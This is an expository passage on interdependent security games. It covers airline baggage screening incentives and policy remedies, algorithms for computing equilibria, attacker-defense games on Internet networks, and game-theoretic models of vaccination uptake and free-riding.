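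Liability law addresses the externality directly. If an airline had to pay for planes that its transferred bags destroyed, it would screen at any price below 280, whether or not the other airline did. Kunreuther and Heal give the limit as (p + q)L, or 300, which is correct only if the other airline screens. At prices below 280, liability would solve both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination problem.

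The obstacle is proving where the harm came from. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the suitcase and trace its route. Kunreuther and Heal think the cost of such disputes favours having everyone bear their own losses, except in clear cases of negligence. Insurance normally works this way, with each insurer paying for its own customers' losses, whoever caused them.

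The law may also exempt careless residents from liability for the externality, which is the damage that spreads to their neighbors. Kunreuther and Heal cite a New York case, *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, for the rule that someone who negligently sets fire to a building is liable to its owner but not to the owners of other buildings the fire reaches.

### Fines and subsidies

Enforcing a fine requires checking only whether an airline screens, not tracing a bomb. To remove the equilibrium in which nobody protects, the fine must exceed the difference between the cost of protection and its value when nobody else has it. For the two airlines, when screening costs 185, the difference is 185 − 180 = 5, so any fine above 5 makes screening the better choice whatever the other airline does. For the ten computers, when protection costs 150, the fine must exceed 72.5.

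A subsidy has the same effect on the players' choices as a fine of the same size. But Kunreuther and Heal note that the government has to pay the subsidy, while a successful fine raises no money because everyone complies. Subsidising all ten computer owners would cost about 725, and subsidising only the seven who tip the others would cost 508. A credible threat to fine all ten would cost nothing beyond enforcement.

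If screening costs 250, the fine must exceed 70 to guarantee that the two airlines start screening, and must stay above 50 to keep them from stopping. A government that withdrew the fine after a successful first year would see both airlines stop. If screening cost 185, the government could withdraw the fine and both would continue, as long as each expected the other to.

To set the right amount, the government must know p, q, L and the price of protection, and for terrorism it can only guess at p. When protection is clearly worthwhile for the group, too large a fine does no harm, because the airlines buy protection instead of paying it. But if screening costs more than all the damage it prevents, a large fine still makes the airlines buy screening.

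### Mandates and inspections

A government can also require protection. Kunreuther and Heal recommend this when full protection and no protection are both equilibria and players are stuck in the second because each expects the others to do nothing. A mandate gives each player a reason to expect the others to protect themselves, and each is better off complying if the others do. Kunreuther and Heal also support regulation when the damage reaches outsiders. For instance, a building's collapse can disrupt the local economy, a loss its owner has no reason to consider. This may justify a building code.

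Enforcement matters much more in a prisoner's dilemma. An airline that expects the other to comply would lose 15 by cheating if protection costs 185, but would gain 50 if it costs 250. In the second case, if inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the fine would have to be over 500 to deter cheating.

Governments may not have enough inspectors to check that firms meet a standard, so Kunreuther and Heal suggest using private third-party inspectors, with insurance as an added incentive. Firms would work out for themselves how to meet the standard. In *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, Kunreuther and Heal return to well-enforced regulation and add multi-year insurance contracts, partly because behavioural biases lead people to put off protection until it is too late.

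### Industry associations

An industry can sometimes organise protection without the government. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could have persuaded its members that they would all gain from screening. Such persuasion is enough if the airlines face only a coordination problem and trust each other to keep their word.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the association needs a penalty. Airlines can refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen, which protects them and costs the other airline business. At a price of 250, the threat works if an airline that doesn't screen would lose more than the 50 it saves when it loses its connecting passengers. Kunreuther and Heal add that the association could give its members a seal of approval, or that airlines that screen could publicly name those that don't, so that passengers would avoid them.

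Refusing bags also costs the refusing airline money, because it loses connecting passengers too. The threat is therefore weak against a large airline that supplies much of the other airlines' traffic, and that may be the airline whose screening matters most. An association also won't adopt a rule that its members can't afford. Kunreuther and Heal expected airlines in that position to resist and ask the government to pay for the security measures, and they noted in 2002 that the airlines had already done so.

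## Computing the equilibria: the Kearns and Ortiz algorithms

Two airlines have only four combinations of choices to check for an equilibrium, but fifty airlines have more than a quadrillion, even if none of them randomises. In 2003, Kearns and Ortiz worked out which equilibria a computer can find without checking every combination, and which it probably cannot find in a reasonable time.

In their version of the game, every player can be different. Player i has its own cost Cᵢ, loss Lᵢ and direct risk pᵢ, and an unprotected player j passes a loss to player i with probability qⱼᵢ. Let aᵢ be 1 if player i invests in protection and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected cost is then

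aᵢCᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)pᵢLᵢ + [1 − (1 − aᵢ)pᵢ](1 − sᵢ)Lᵢ.

Here sᵢ, the player's safety from others, is the probability that none of them passes it a loss. It equals the product of 1 − qⱼᵢ over every unprotected player j.

The first term is the price of protection, and the second is the expected loss from the player's own direct risk. At most one of these two is above zero. The third is the expected loss caused by the other players, which counts only if the player hasn't already suffered a direct loss.

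Comparing the costs at aᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = 0 shows that a player should invest if sᵢ is greater than rᵢ/pᵢ, where rᵢ = Cᵢ/Lᵢ. For the two airlines, when screening costs 185, r/p is 0.185/0.2 = 0.925. An airline's safety from the other is 1 if the other screens and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it should screen only if the other does.

### Finding one equilibrium

When another player invests, sᵢ can only go up. Kearns and Ortiz use this to find a pure equilibrium:

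1. Check whether everyone investing is an equilibrium, and whether no one investing is. If either is, stop.
2. Otherwise, at least one player would refuse to invest even if everyone else did, and at least one would invest even if no one else did. These choices are dominant, so fix them.
3. Go back to step 1 with the remaining players, treating the fixed choices as given.

Suppose three airlines each have p = 0.1 and L = 1,000, and each passes a bomb to each of the others with probability 0.1. Screening is worth 100 to an airline if both others screen, 90 if one does and 81 if neither does. Screening costs the first airline 70, the second 95 and the third 120. The first airline therefore always screens and the third never does, so there is no equilibrium in which all three screen or none do. Screening is then worth 90 to the second airline, which is less than its cost of 95, so only the first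 airline screens in equilibrium.

The number of steps in the algorithm grows at most with the square of the number of players, or O(n²), because it fixes each player's choice at most once and each time updates the safety of at most n − 1 others. For 50 airlines, that means a few thousand steps.

Chan and Ortiz, in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, describe an even simpler method for games of complements. It starts with nobody protected, lets everyone who would gain from protection buy it, and repeats until nobody else wants to. Anyone who buys protection in this process would also buy it in every other equilibrium, because the other players are at least as well protected there. The method therefore finds the equilibrium with the least protection, which is the worst one for every player. Starting with everyone protected and letting players give up protection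 finds the best one.

Two quick runs give the social costs of the worst and best equilibria, even if players can randomise. Dividing these by the cost of the social optimum gives the price of anarchy and the price of stability, which measure the shortfall. The optimum needs a separate calculation. The first method can also test a proposed tipping set by fixing its members as protected and checking whether everyone else then chooses protection.

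### Finding every equilibrium when risk spreads evenly

The extremes may not be the most realistic equilibria. Kearns and Ortiz point out that in large apartment buildings some owners have sprinklers and others don't, so they also looked for equilibria in between. They found an efficient way to compute all of them for *uniform transfer* games, in which each player j has the same probability δⱼ of passing a loss to any other player, though δⱼ can differ between players.

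In these games, a single number S summarises everyone's behaviour. It is the product of 1 − (1 − xⱼ)δⱼ over all players j, where xⱼ is the probability that player j invests. Dividing S by a player's own factor gives the probability that the player is safe from the others.

Kearns and Ortiz first used this to find approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. They adapted a method that Kearns and Mansour developed for games with such a summary. The method's error depends on the largest δ, which limits how much any one player can change S. For luggage, δ shrinks as the number of airlines grows, so the approximation improves, but this doesn't happen for a computer virus.

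The approximation is useless for the two airlines. With the loss scaled to 1, an airline never gains more than 0.015 by changing its choice, so every outcome, even one airline screening alone, is an equilibrium to within 0.015. The largest δ is 0.1, so the approximation error could easily exceed 0.015.

The exact algorithm avoids this problem by using S to sort the players into three groups. An investing player's own factor is 1, so its safety from the others is S. A player that doesn't invest has a factor of 1 − δ, so its safety is S/(1 − δ). A player randomises only if its safety is exactly r/p. In any equilibrium, therefore:

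| Player | Condition |
|---|---|
| Always invests | r/p ≤ S |
| Randomises | (1 − δ)r/p < S < r/p |
| Never invests | S ≤ (1 − δ)r/p |

Everyone who always invests therefore has a lower r/p than everyone who doesn't. Everyone who randomises has a lower (1 − δ)r/p than everyone who never invests. Kearns and Ortiz call this the Ordering Lemma, though the printed version swaps the labels of the randomising and non-investing groups.

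Because of these two orderings, the algorithm has to test only a few of the possible ways to split the players:

1. Put everyone in the investing group and test whether that is an equilibrium.
2. Move the player with the highest r/p from the investing group to the randomising group.
3. Test this split. Then move the randomising players to the non-investing group one at a time, starting with the highest (1 − δ)r/p, and test again after each move.
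4. Return those players to the randomising group, move the investing player with the next highest r/p there as well, and repeat step 3. Stop after doing this for every player.

To test a split with m randomising players, where m is at least two, the algorithm first calculates what S must be for all of them to be indifferent. Multiply their values of r/p together, divide by the product of 1 − δ over the non-investing players, and take the (m − 1)th root. Each randomising player must then invest with probability

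xⱼ = [S pⱼ/rⱼ − (1 − δⱼ)]/δⱼ.

The split fails if any of these probabilities is not between 0 and 1, or if any other player would gain by changing its choice.

If only one player randomises, it must happen to be exactly indifferent, and a range of probabilities may then work. For example, suppose that screening costs 200 for airline 1 and 185 for airline 2. If airline 2 always screens, airline 1 is indifferent. Airline 2 will keep screening as long as airline 1 screens with a probability of at least 1/4, so every probability from 1/4 to 1 gives an equilibrium. Kearns and Ortiz call such a range a connected set of equilibria, and they also count a single isolated equilibrium as a connected set.

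### The two airlines by hand

With two identical airlines, r/p = 0.925 and δ = 0.1, there are six splits to test.

| Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invests | Invests | Equilibrium |
| Randomises | Invests | Fails, because airline 1 would rather invest |
| Does not invest | Invests | Fails, because airline 1 would rather invest |
| Randomises | Randomises | Equilibrium |
| Does not invest | Randomises | Fails, because airline 2 would rather not invest |
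| Does not invest | Does not invest | Equilibrium |

When both randomise, S = 0.925² and each airline invests with probability (0.925 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1/4. An airline that invests pays 185 and expects to lose 0.75 × 100 = 75 to the other's bombs, for a total of 260. An airline that doesn't invest expects to lose 200 to its own bombs and 0.8 × 75 = 60 to the other's, again a total of 260. This expected cost is lower than the 280 each bears when neither invests, but much higher than the 185 when both do.

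The mixed equilibrium is probably a poor prediction of what airlines would do, because if one airline became slightly more likely than 1/4 to screen, the other would want to screen for certain. Strangely, a higher price also leads to more screening in this equilibrium. If screening cost 195 instead of 185, each airline would have to screen with probability 3/4 to keep the other indifferent, and the expected cost would fall to 220. The mixed equilibrium makes more sense as a dividing line, since 1/4 is the minimum confidence, found earlier, that an airline needs in the other's screening before it will screen too.

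The algorithm works in the same way for unequal players. In the earlier example with computers A, B and C, protection cost 170, 190 and 170, and δ was 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Three of the ten splits give equilibria. Either everyone invests, no one does, or the owners invest with probabilities of about 92%, 36% and 75%.

For n players, there are n(n + 3)/2 + 1 splits to test, and each gives at most one connected set of equilibria. A uniform transfer game with 100 players therefore has at most 5,151 connected sets, and at most 100 of those are ranges rather than single points. By contrast, Heal and Kunreuther had written that the number of possible equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players.

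### When the computation becomes hard

Real risks rarely spread evenly, which is why Kearns and Ortiz couldn't use the exact algorithm on their own airline reservation data. When each player can harm only a few neighbours, as with fires in a block of flats, players have different neighbours, so no single S describes the danger to all of them.

Kearns and Ortiz asked whether, when some players' choices are already given, the other players' choices can be filled in to form a pure equilibrium. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, even if each player affects at most three others and δ is the same for everyone. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no one knows a quick method.

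The proof, which the paper leaves out, starts from the NP-complete problem of choosing exactly one item from each of many overlapping groups of three. A security game could express this rule through two players who share the same three neighbours. The first player must invest, but is willing to only if at least one neighbour does. The second must not invest, but would want to if two or more neighbours did. Both are satisfied only if exactly one neighbour invests. When many such groups overlap, satisfying the rule for one group may break it for another.

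Finding all the equilibria is at least as hard as this problem. But the best and worst equilibria are easy to find on any network, and it is also easy to test a tipping set. Members of a tipping set may act against their own interests because someone is paying them, whereas in the hard problem every player must be content with its choice. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, so the problem may be much easier on a particular network.

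### Protection against other people's risks

Chan and Ortiz generalise the game by letting protection block some of the harm that comes from others. They use α for the probability that a protected player's defences fail to stop a loss passed on by someone else. Baggage screening in the original model has α = 1, and a perfect vaccine has α = 0. A player now invests if

r − p < (1 − p − α)(1 − s).

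A player's choice is therefore a complement to other players' choices if α is greater than 1 − p, and a substitute for them if α is less. The same threshold separated the two types in the earlier case where screening caught some transferred bombs. One game can include players of both types.

With substitutes, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose Ann can infect only Ben, Ben can infect only Cleo, and Cleo can infect only Ann. With the same risks as in the first vaccine example, a perfect vaccine that costs 50 is worth 58 to someone whose possible infector is unvaccinated and 40 if the infector is vaccinated. If Ann gets vaccinated, Ben doesn't, so Cleo does, and then Ann no longer wants to. The only equilibrium is for each of them to get vaccinated with probability 4/9. A ring of four does have a pure equilibrium, in which every second person gets vaccinated. Chan and Ortiz prove that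 such rings have a pure equilibrium only if the number of players is even.

| Types of player | Finding one pure equilibrium | Finding all equilibria with uniform transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Complements only | Always exists, O(n²) time | O(n⁴) time |
| Substitutes only | May not exist, difficulty unknown | O(n⁴) time, but only for equilibria that fit an assumed ordering |
| Both | NP-complete to decide whether one exists | Polynomial time, with the same restriction |

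In the mixed case, they show that a game can encode a logic puzzle. Each statement in the puzzle becomes a complement player, and each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of substitute players who must make opposite choices. The game has a pure equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution.

Chan and Ortiz also simulated games on six real networks, ranging from a 34-member karate club to about 37,000 Enron email users. A higher α means that protection is worse at stopping harm from others. In the karate club, with costs between 30% and 60% of the loss, about 40% of players invested when α averaged 0.4, and about 88% invested when it averaged 0.8.

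This result depends heavily on how they chose the other numbers. They picked each player's direct risk so that its decision could depend on what the others did. This requires p to be at least r for a complement player, so that protection is worthwhile when everyone else has it, and at most r for a substitute player, so that it isn't. The complement players therefore had higher direct risks relative to their costs, which probably helps explain why nearly all of them invested and most of the substitute players didn't.

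### A deliberate attacker

*Interdependent Defense Games* replaces the fixed risk of a bad event with an attacker who chooses whether to attack and which player, or site, to target. Now p is the probability that an attack on an unprotected site causes a loss there, and q is the probability that the loss passes to another site. The attacker tries to maximize damage minus the cost of the attack, and can attack only one site at a time.

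These games have no pure equilibrium if protection costs less than the expected loss from an attack that is sure to happen, and an attack costs less than the damage it would do. If the attacker always chose the same site, that site would protect itself and the attacker would look elsewhere. If the attacker never attacked, no one would buy protection, and attacking would become worthwhile.

When protection doesn't stop losses from other sites, the mixed equilibrium is easy to calculate. Suppose three sites each have L = 1,000, C = 150 and p = 0.5, and an attack costs 100. A site is indifferent about protection if the attacker targets it with probability 150/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.3, so the attacker targets each site with that probability and does nothing the remaining 10% of the time.

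Site A can also pass a loss to each of the others with probability 0.2, so an attack on it does an expected 900 of damage if it is unprotected, compared with 500 for the others. To make the attacker indifferent, A must protect itself with probability 8/9, and each of the others must protect itself with probability 4/5. A is more likely to protect itself because it could harm its neighbours, even though it doesn't care about them. It is only responding to the attacker's interest in it, though *Interdependent Defense Games* describes this as an implicit form of cooperation.

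If a fourth site like B and C joined the game, the attacker would have to target each site with probability 0.3 to keep all four indifferent, but these probabilities would add up to more than 1. In the new equilibrium, A protects itself with probability only 4/9, and the other three never do. With more targets to choose from, the attacker can keep the risk to each of those three too low to justify protection.

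The general algorithm sorts the sites by how much the attacker would gain from attacking them if they were unprotected, then works down the list until the attack probabilities add up to 1. For n sites, this takes O(n log n) time, which grows only slightly faster than n. The game almost always has just one equilibrium.

Computing equilibria is harder when protection also blocks losses from other sites. Chan and Ortiz (2015), in *Computing Nash Equilibrium in Interdependent Defense Games*, show that there is probably no efficient way to check whether a given attack strategy can be part of an equilibrium. They also give a method that approximates an equilibrium as closely as desired in reasonable time, but only if the network of sites is a tree that branches from a single source.

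For larger networks, *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* (2017) uses a trial-and-error method in which the sites and the attacker start with random strategies and repeatedly adjust them towards ones that would do better. The method was tested on a map of the Internet from March 2010, with 27,106 separately run networks as the sites and about 100,000 links between them. Each round of adjustment took a second or two.

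In one version with fixed costs and losses, the method always found an exact equilibrium in which no site bought protection. The attacker focused on about 1,000 sites, mostly ones with few or no outgoing links. Protection cost a thousandth of the loss, so a site without outgoing links would have bought it only if the probability of being attacked were above about 0.0011. An attacker who spreads one attack evenly over 1,000 sites attacks each with probability 0.001, just below that threshold, as in the example with four sites.

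The results with random costs and losses are less reliable. The method found only approximate equilibria, with errors of 0.002 to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it failed to reach 0.001 within 2,000 rounds. Combining it with a faster method later reduced the error to 0.0006 in some of the games. But protection in these games typically cost about 0.001 on a similar scale, so an error of 0.005 is several times that cost. The sites' behaviour changed a lot with the size of the error, from nearly always or nearly never investing to investing with a probability closer to one half.

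### Predicting equilibria with a neural network

*BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict equilibria directly. In its games, players choose any amount of effort, and each player's effort also protects its neighbours. For example, suppose two neighbours each get half as much protection from a unit of the other's effort as from a unit of their own, and each player's utility is the logarithm of its total protection, minus its effort. In equilibrium, each puts in 2/3 of a unit, while the social optimum is 1 unit each.

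The usual way to solve such a game is to let all the players repeatedly move part of the way towards their best response until nothing changes. BRAID imitates this with a neural network in which each player is a node. In each round, every node receives signals from its neighbours, weighted by the strength of their links, and updates itself with a learned rule. After a fixed number of rounds, usually 15 or 20, the network outputs its prediction.

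Nowrouzi and colleagues generated 10,000 solved games for each type and size of game, and set aside 1,500 for testing. In games with 3 to 200 players, the average error in predicted effort was below 0.5% for two types of game and below 2% for the third. Predictions of how effort would respond to small changes in the game were less accurate, with errors of 2% to 7% for changes in a player's costs and 11% to 31% for changes in the strength of a link. The errors for link strength are a significant weakness for anyone using the predictions to decide which links to weaken.

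The main advantage is speed, which Nowrouzi and colleagues measured on the type of game that is slowest to solve in the usual way.

| Players | Usual method | BRAID on the same processor | BRAID on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 112 ms | 3.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 30 | 129 ms | 6.4 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 50 | 120 ms | 13.4 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 100 | 115 ms | 21.0 ms | 4.6 ms |

The headline figure of 43 times faster comes from the three-player games and compares different hardware. With 100 players on the same processor, BRAID is 5.5 times faster than the usual method. The usual method takes about a tenth of a second when it works, so the difference matters mainly to someone solving thousands of similar games. But in 22% of the 100-player games, the usual method hadn't settled after 5,000 rounds.

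BRAID also needs separate training for each size of network. When the usual method failed to solve a training game, the researchers drew a new one. This leaves a bias towards easy games, because every replacement also had to be solvable, although the researchers argue that it avoids one. They also chose costs and links so that nearly every player made some effort, which leaves out games in which some players rely entirely on their neighbours.

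The network gives one answer per game, which suits these games because they seem to have only one equilibrium. The researchers solved 100 of them from 11 starting points each, and for each game they got the same result every time. The airlines' game has three equilibria, so a single prediction couldn't show that both a good and a bad outcome are possible.

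## Vaccination when everyone mixes with everyone

Unlike baggage screening, a fully effective vaccine is worth less to each person as more of the others get it. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben could also catch the disease from an outside source, so each would have wanted a cheap enough vaccine even if the other had been vaccinated. If all infections come from within the group, the last unvaccinated person is safe once everyone else is vaccinated and won't accept even a slight cost to get the vaccine, so full vaccination can't be an equilibrium. Having nobody vaccinated may not be one either, because the disease may then be common enough to make the vaccine attractive. In that case, some people get vaccinated and the rest *free-ride* on herd immunity, the protection that immune people give others by not infecting them.

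### The Bauch and Earn model

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, calculated the level at which a population's vaccination coverage would settle. In their model, parents decide whether to vaccinate each newborn against a disease that people can catch only once. The vaccine never fails, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and the population is so large that one child's vaccination has no noticeable effect on the others' risk. According to *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (2024), this approach also assumes that all parents have the same information and assess the risk in the same way, and that coverage follows their decisions without delay.

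R0 is the average number of people that one case would infect if everyone were susceptible. When the disease is at a steady level, each case infects one other person on average, so a fraction 1/R0 of the population is susceptible. Susceptible people die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else, so they make up 1/R0 of all deaths. In a population of constant size, 1/R0 of each generation therefore never gets the vaccine or the disease.

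If parents vaccinate a fraction v of newborns, these lucky people all come from the remaining 1 − v. An unvaccinated child's chance of escaping the disease is therefore 1/R0 divided by 1 − v, and the child's lifetime risk of catching it is

1 − 1/(R0(1 − v)).

With R0 = 5, the risk is 80% if nobody is vaccinated, 50% at 60% coverage, and 20% at 75% coverage. It reaches zero at 80% coverage, the herd-immunity threshold 1 − 1/R0.

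Parents are indifferent when this risk equals r, the cost of vaccination divided by the loss from infection. Solving for coverage gives

v* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)).

More parents vaccinate when coverage is below v*, because the risk is then greater than r, and fewer do when it is above v*. Equilibrium coverage is below the herd-immunity threshold whenever r is positive, and it is zero if r is at least 1 − 1/R0. Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula for a perfect vaccine in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, but write it in terms of 1/r.

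The next table shows two diseases, both with r = 0.2.

| | R0 = 5 | R0 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium coverage | 75% | 17% |
| Herd-immunity threshold | 80% | 33% |
| Share of each generation infected in equilibrium | 5% | 17% |
| Equilibrium cost divided by optimal cost | 1.25 | 3 |

### What free-riding costs

As long as the disease persists, a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of each generation becomes immune, through either vaccination or infection. Each extra vaccination therefore prevents one infection somewhere in the population. This is worth L to society, but parents count only the benefit to their own child, which in equilibrium is rL, equal to the cost of vaccination. Once vaccination coverage reaches the threshold 1 − 1/R0, another vaccination prevents no infections. The social optimum is therefore to vaccinate up to this threshold whenever vaccination costs less than infection.

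In equilibrium, vaccinated people incur a cost of C and unvaccinated people expect to lose C, so the average cost is C. At the optimum, a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of people incur C and the rest incur nothing, so the average cost is C(1 − 1/R0). The ratio of the two averages is R0/(R0 − 1), which gives the 1.25 and 3 in the table. These figures come from the model and don't measure the cost of any real disease. Because there is only one equilibrium, each figure is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

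The ratio doesn't depend on r, as long as some parents vaccinate. But the extra cost per person is C/R0, so if the vaccine is very cheap and safe, the loss from free-riding is small even when the ratio is 3.

Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum would make nobody worse off, but only the people who remain unvaccinated would gain. With R0 = 5, 80% of people would incur C, which equals their expected loss in equilibrium, while the other 20% would lose nothing. Each person due to be vaccinated would then be better off refusing, so an agreement to reach the threshold would need enforcement. Ideally, the unvaccinated 20% would be the people for whom vaccination is most dangerous.

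Vaccinating everyone would cost C per person, the same as the equilibrium. A universal mandate would therefore eliminate the disease without lowering the total cost in this model. But the model leaves out the large benefit of eventually being able to stop vaccinating if the disease disappears everywhere.

A disease can persist even when coverage is only slightly below the elimination threshold. With R0 = 15 and r = 0.2, equilibrium coverage is 91.7% and the threshold is 93.3%. This shortfall of less than two percentage points is also the share of each generation that catches the disease, because each vaccination short of the threshold leads to one infection.

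The model also predicts that, once people start to vaccinate, a more infectious disease infects fewer people. When r = 0.2, the infected share peaks at 20% at an R0 of 1.25, then falls because parents vaccinate more as the danger grows. *Contagion Exposure and Protection Technology* (Cerdeiro, 2015) found a similar pattern for diseases that people can catch repeatedly. With a durable vaccine, infection can become less common as people meet more often, and the welfare lost by leaving the decision to individuals can fall too. But if protection expires when a person becomes infected, as when a virus forces a computer's owner to reinstall the antivirus software, people's choices become complements, and there can be a tipping point between full protection and none.

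A partial subsidy for vaccination raises coverage but leaves it below the threshold. Halving r from 0.2 to 0.1 raises coverage from 75% to 78% for R0 = 5, and from 17% to 26% for R0 = 1.5. To reach the threshold, the subsidy must cover the whole cost, including parents' time and any side effects. In *The Vaccination Game*, Heal and Kunreuther (2005) calculate separate subsidies for reaching the social optimum and for eradicating the disease. In Bauch and Earn's model, the two goals require the same subsidy.

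### A single epidemic

For influenza, people decide every year, and the risk that matters is the risk of catching the disease in one season. Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018), in *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage*, use a standard model of one epidemic in which an unvaccinated person's risk x satisfies

1 − x = e^(−R0(1 − v)x).

With r = 0.2, equilibrium coverage is 78% for R0 = 5 and 26% for R0 = 1.5. The thresholds are still 80% and 33%, so both gaps are smaller than in the lifetime model. But the cost ratios are still 1.25 and 3, because the average cost per person in equilibrium is again C and the optimal coverage is again the threshold.

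Near the threshold, each extra vaccination prevents almost two infections in a single epidemic. So when a vaccine costs between one and two times as much as the infection, continuing a programme that has already brought coverage close to the threshold costs less than stopping there, even though vaccinating nobody may have cost the least. Xin and colleagues describe this as throwing good money after bad.

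### When people's costs differ

People differ in how much they would suffer from the disease or the vaccine. *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information* (Amann and Alyousuf, 2026) compares equilibrium and optimal coverage when these differences are taken into account. It assumes that an unvaccinated person's risk is proportional to the share of people who are unvaccinated, so the disease dies out only if everyone is vaccinated.

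Suppose that if nobody were vaccinated, the largest expected loss from the disease would be five times the largest cost of vaccination. Their formulas then give the following results.

| What varies between people | Equilibrium coverage | Optimal coverage | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 90% | 1.05 |
| Loss from infection | 55% | 63% | 1.03 |
| Cost of vaccination | 83% | 91% | 1.07 |

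Coverage is too low in all three cases, but the cost ratios are much smaller than in Bauch and Earn's model, mainly because of the assumption about risk. Without a threshold, the benefit of each further vaccination declines gradually, so stopping somewhat short of the optimum does little harm. Differences between people contribute little, since the ratio is only 1.05 even when everyone is identical. When only the loss from infection varies, a subsidy of one-third of the cost of vaccination is enough to reach the optimum.

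The coverage gap alone is therefore a poor measure of how much free-riding raises the total cost. In Bauch and Earn's model with R0 = 5, a gap of 5 percentage points raises it by 25%. Here, gaps of 8 to 10 points raise it by only 3% to 7%.

### Imperfect vaccines

A vaccine can fail in two ways. An *all-or-nothing* vaccine protects some recipients completely and others not at all. A *leaky* vaccine reduces every recipient's chance of infection at each exposure. The distinction made no difference for Ann and Ben, who could infect each other only once, but it can change the type of game when people are exposed repeatedly over a lifetime.

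When a disease is very common, people with a leaky vaccine are exposed to it so often that many eventually catch it anyway. If more of their neighbours get vaccinated, they are exposed less often, and the vaccine is more likely to protect them for life. One person's vaccination can then make another's more worthwhile. Heal and Kunreuther were therefore right that an imperfect vaccine can turn people's vaccinations from substitutes into complements, although the earlier example with an all-or-nothing vaccine did not show this.

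The next table applies Augsburger and colleagues' formulas to a disease with R0 = 15 and a leaky vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

| Coverage | Lifetime risk without the vaccine | Lifetime risk with it | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 41% | 52 points |
| 50% | 90% | 31% | 59 points |
| 75% | 85% | 22% | 63 points |
| 92% | 69% | 10% | 59 points |
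| 98% | 0% | 0% | None |

Suppose infection is 1.7 times as bad as vaccination, so the vaccine is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of infection by at least 59 percentage points. There are three equilibria, with coverage of 0%, 50% and 92%. The middle one is unstable because vaccination becomes less and less worthwhile if coverage falls below 50%, until nobody wants it, while above 50% coverage climbs to 92%. A temporary mandate that raises coverage above 50% could therefore have a lasting effect, as in the baggage game, though 92% is still below the 98% needed to eliminate the disease.

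Several equilibria can exist only under rather special conditions. If the vaccine is good enough to eliminate the disease, R0 must be above about 2.62. Parents must also think that vaccination is quite bad compared with catching the disease. For R0 = 15 and a leaky vaccine with an efficacy of 97%, the formulas give several equilibria only if r is between about 0.64 and 0.70. Parents would have to believe that getting the vaccine was about two-thirds as bad as catching the disease, which seems likely only during a serious vaccine scare.

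In this model, all-or-nothing vaccines can produce only one equilibrium, although Augsburger and colleagues expect several for these vaccines too. If the vaccine works in a fraction e of recipients, it reduces a person's risk by e times the risk of a susceptible person, and that risk always falls as coverage rises.

A better all-or-nothing vaccine can lower uptake. With R0 = 5 and r = 0.2, equilibrium coverage is 92% if the vaccine works in 80% of recipients but only 75% if it works in all of them. People are still better off with the better vaccine, since the average cost falls from 0.25L to 0.2L.

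Sorensen (2023), in *The role of vaccine effectiveness on individual vaccination decisions and welfare*, shows that a more effective vaccine can leave people worse off overall when their number is finite. Suppose that Ann and Ben each have a direct risk of 0.2 and a transfer risk of 0.5, and that L = 100 and C = 21. If an all-or-nothing vaccine works in 94% of recipients, both get vaccinated, at a total expected cost of 44.7. If it works in 95%, a vaccinated neighbour is slightly less dangerous, so vaccination saves the second person only 20.9, which is less than C. That person declines it, and the total expected cost rises to 46. If both still got vaccinated, it would fall to 44.2. Sorensen found that a more effective vaccine always improves the social optimum, so any increase in total cost comes entirely from people's response to the vaccine.

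Jijón, Supervie and Breban (2017) found that with an imperfect vaccine, voluntary vaccination might eliminate a childhood disease such as measles, but only temporarily. The disease can return if parents come to see vaccination as more burdensome relative to treatment.

### Misjudged risks

Low uptake can result from mistaken beliefs about r as well as from free-riding, because parents act on the r they believe in. If they think r is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, coverage for R0 = 5 falls from 75% to 67%. Free-riding then accounts for 5 points of the shortfall below the threshold, and the mistake for another 8. The cost ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.67. Better information could correct the mistake, but that would raise coverage only to 75%.

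Someone who saw only the 67% coverage couldn't tell whether parents had misjudged the risk or r really was 0.4. In Bauch and Earn's model, almost any coverage below the threshold is consistent with some value of r, so low uptake alone is weak evidence for free-riding.

Bauch and Earn concluded that vaccine scares tend to reduce uptake more for diseases with a higher R0. Their formula supports this when a scare is so severe that parents think the vaccine is worse than the disease. Nobody then vaccinates, and the drop is larger for a more infectious disease because its coverage was higher before the scare. Milder scares reduce coverage less for a more infectious disease. If the perceived r rises from 0.2 to 0.4, coverage falls by 17 percentage points for R0 = 1.5, by 8 for R0 = 5, and by 3 for R0 = 15.

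They also concluded that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if parents come to see the vaccine as much safer. In their formula, equilibrium coverage returns to its old level as soon as r does, but the incentive to vaccinate weakens as coverage approaches that level. With R0 = 5 and r back at 0.2, the net benefit of vaccinating a child is 0.6L when coverage is zero, but only 0.03L when coverage is 74%. During a scare in which parents believed r was 1.2, refusing the vaccine would have seemed better by at least 0.4L at any level of coverage.

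### Copying other people

Parents may also copy people they know instead of calculating risks. Bauch's *Dynamic games with imitation predict vaccinating behaviour* models people who learn from each other and respond to how common the disease currently is. Uptake can then oscillate, because parents stop vaccinating when the disease is rare and start again after it returns. The model reproduced the main features of the whooping cough vaccine scare in England and Wales in the 1970s.

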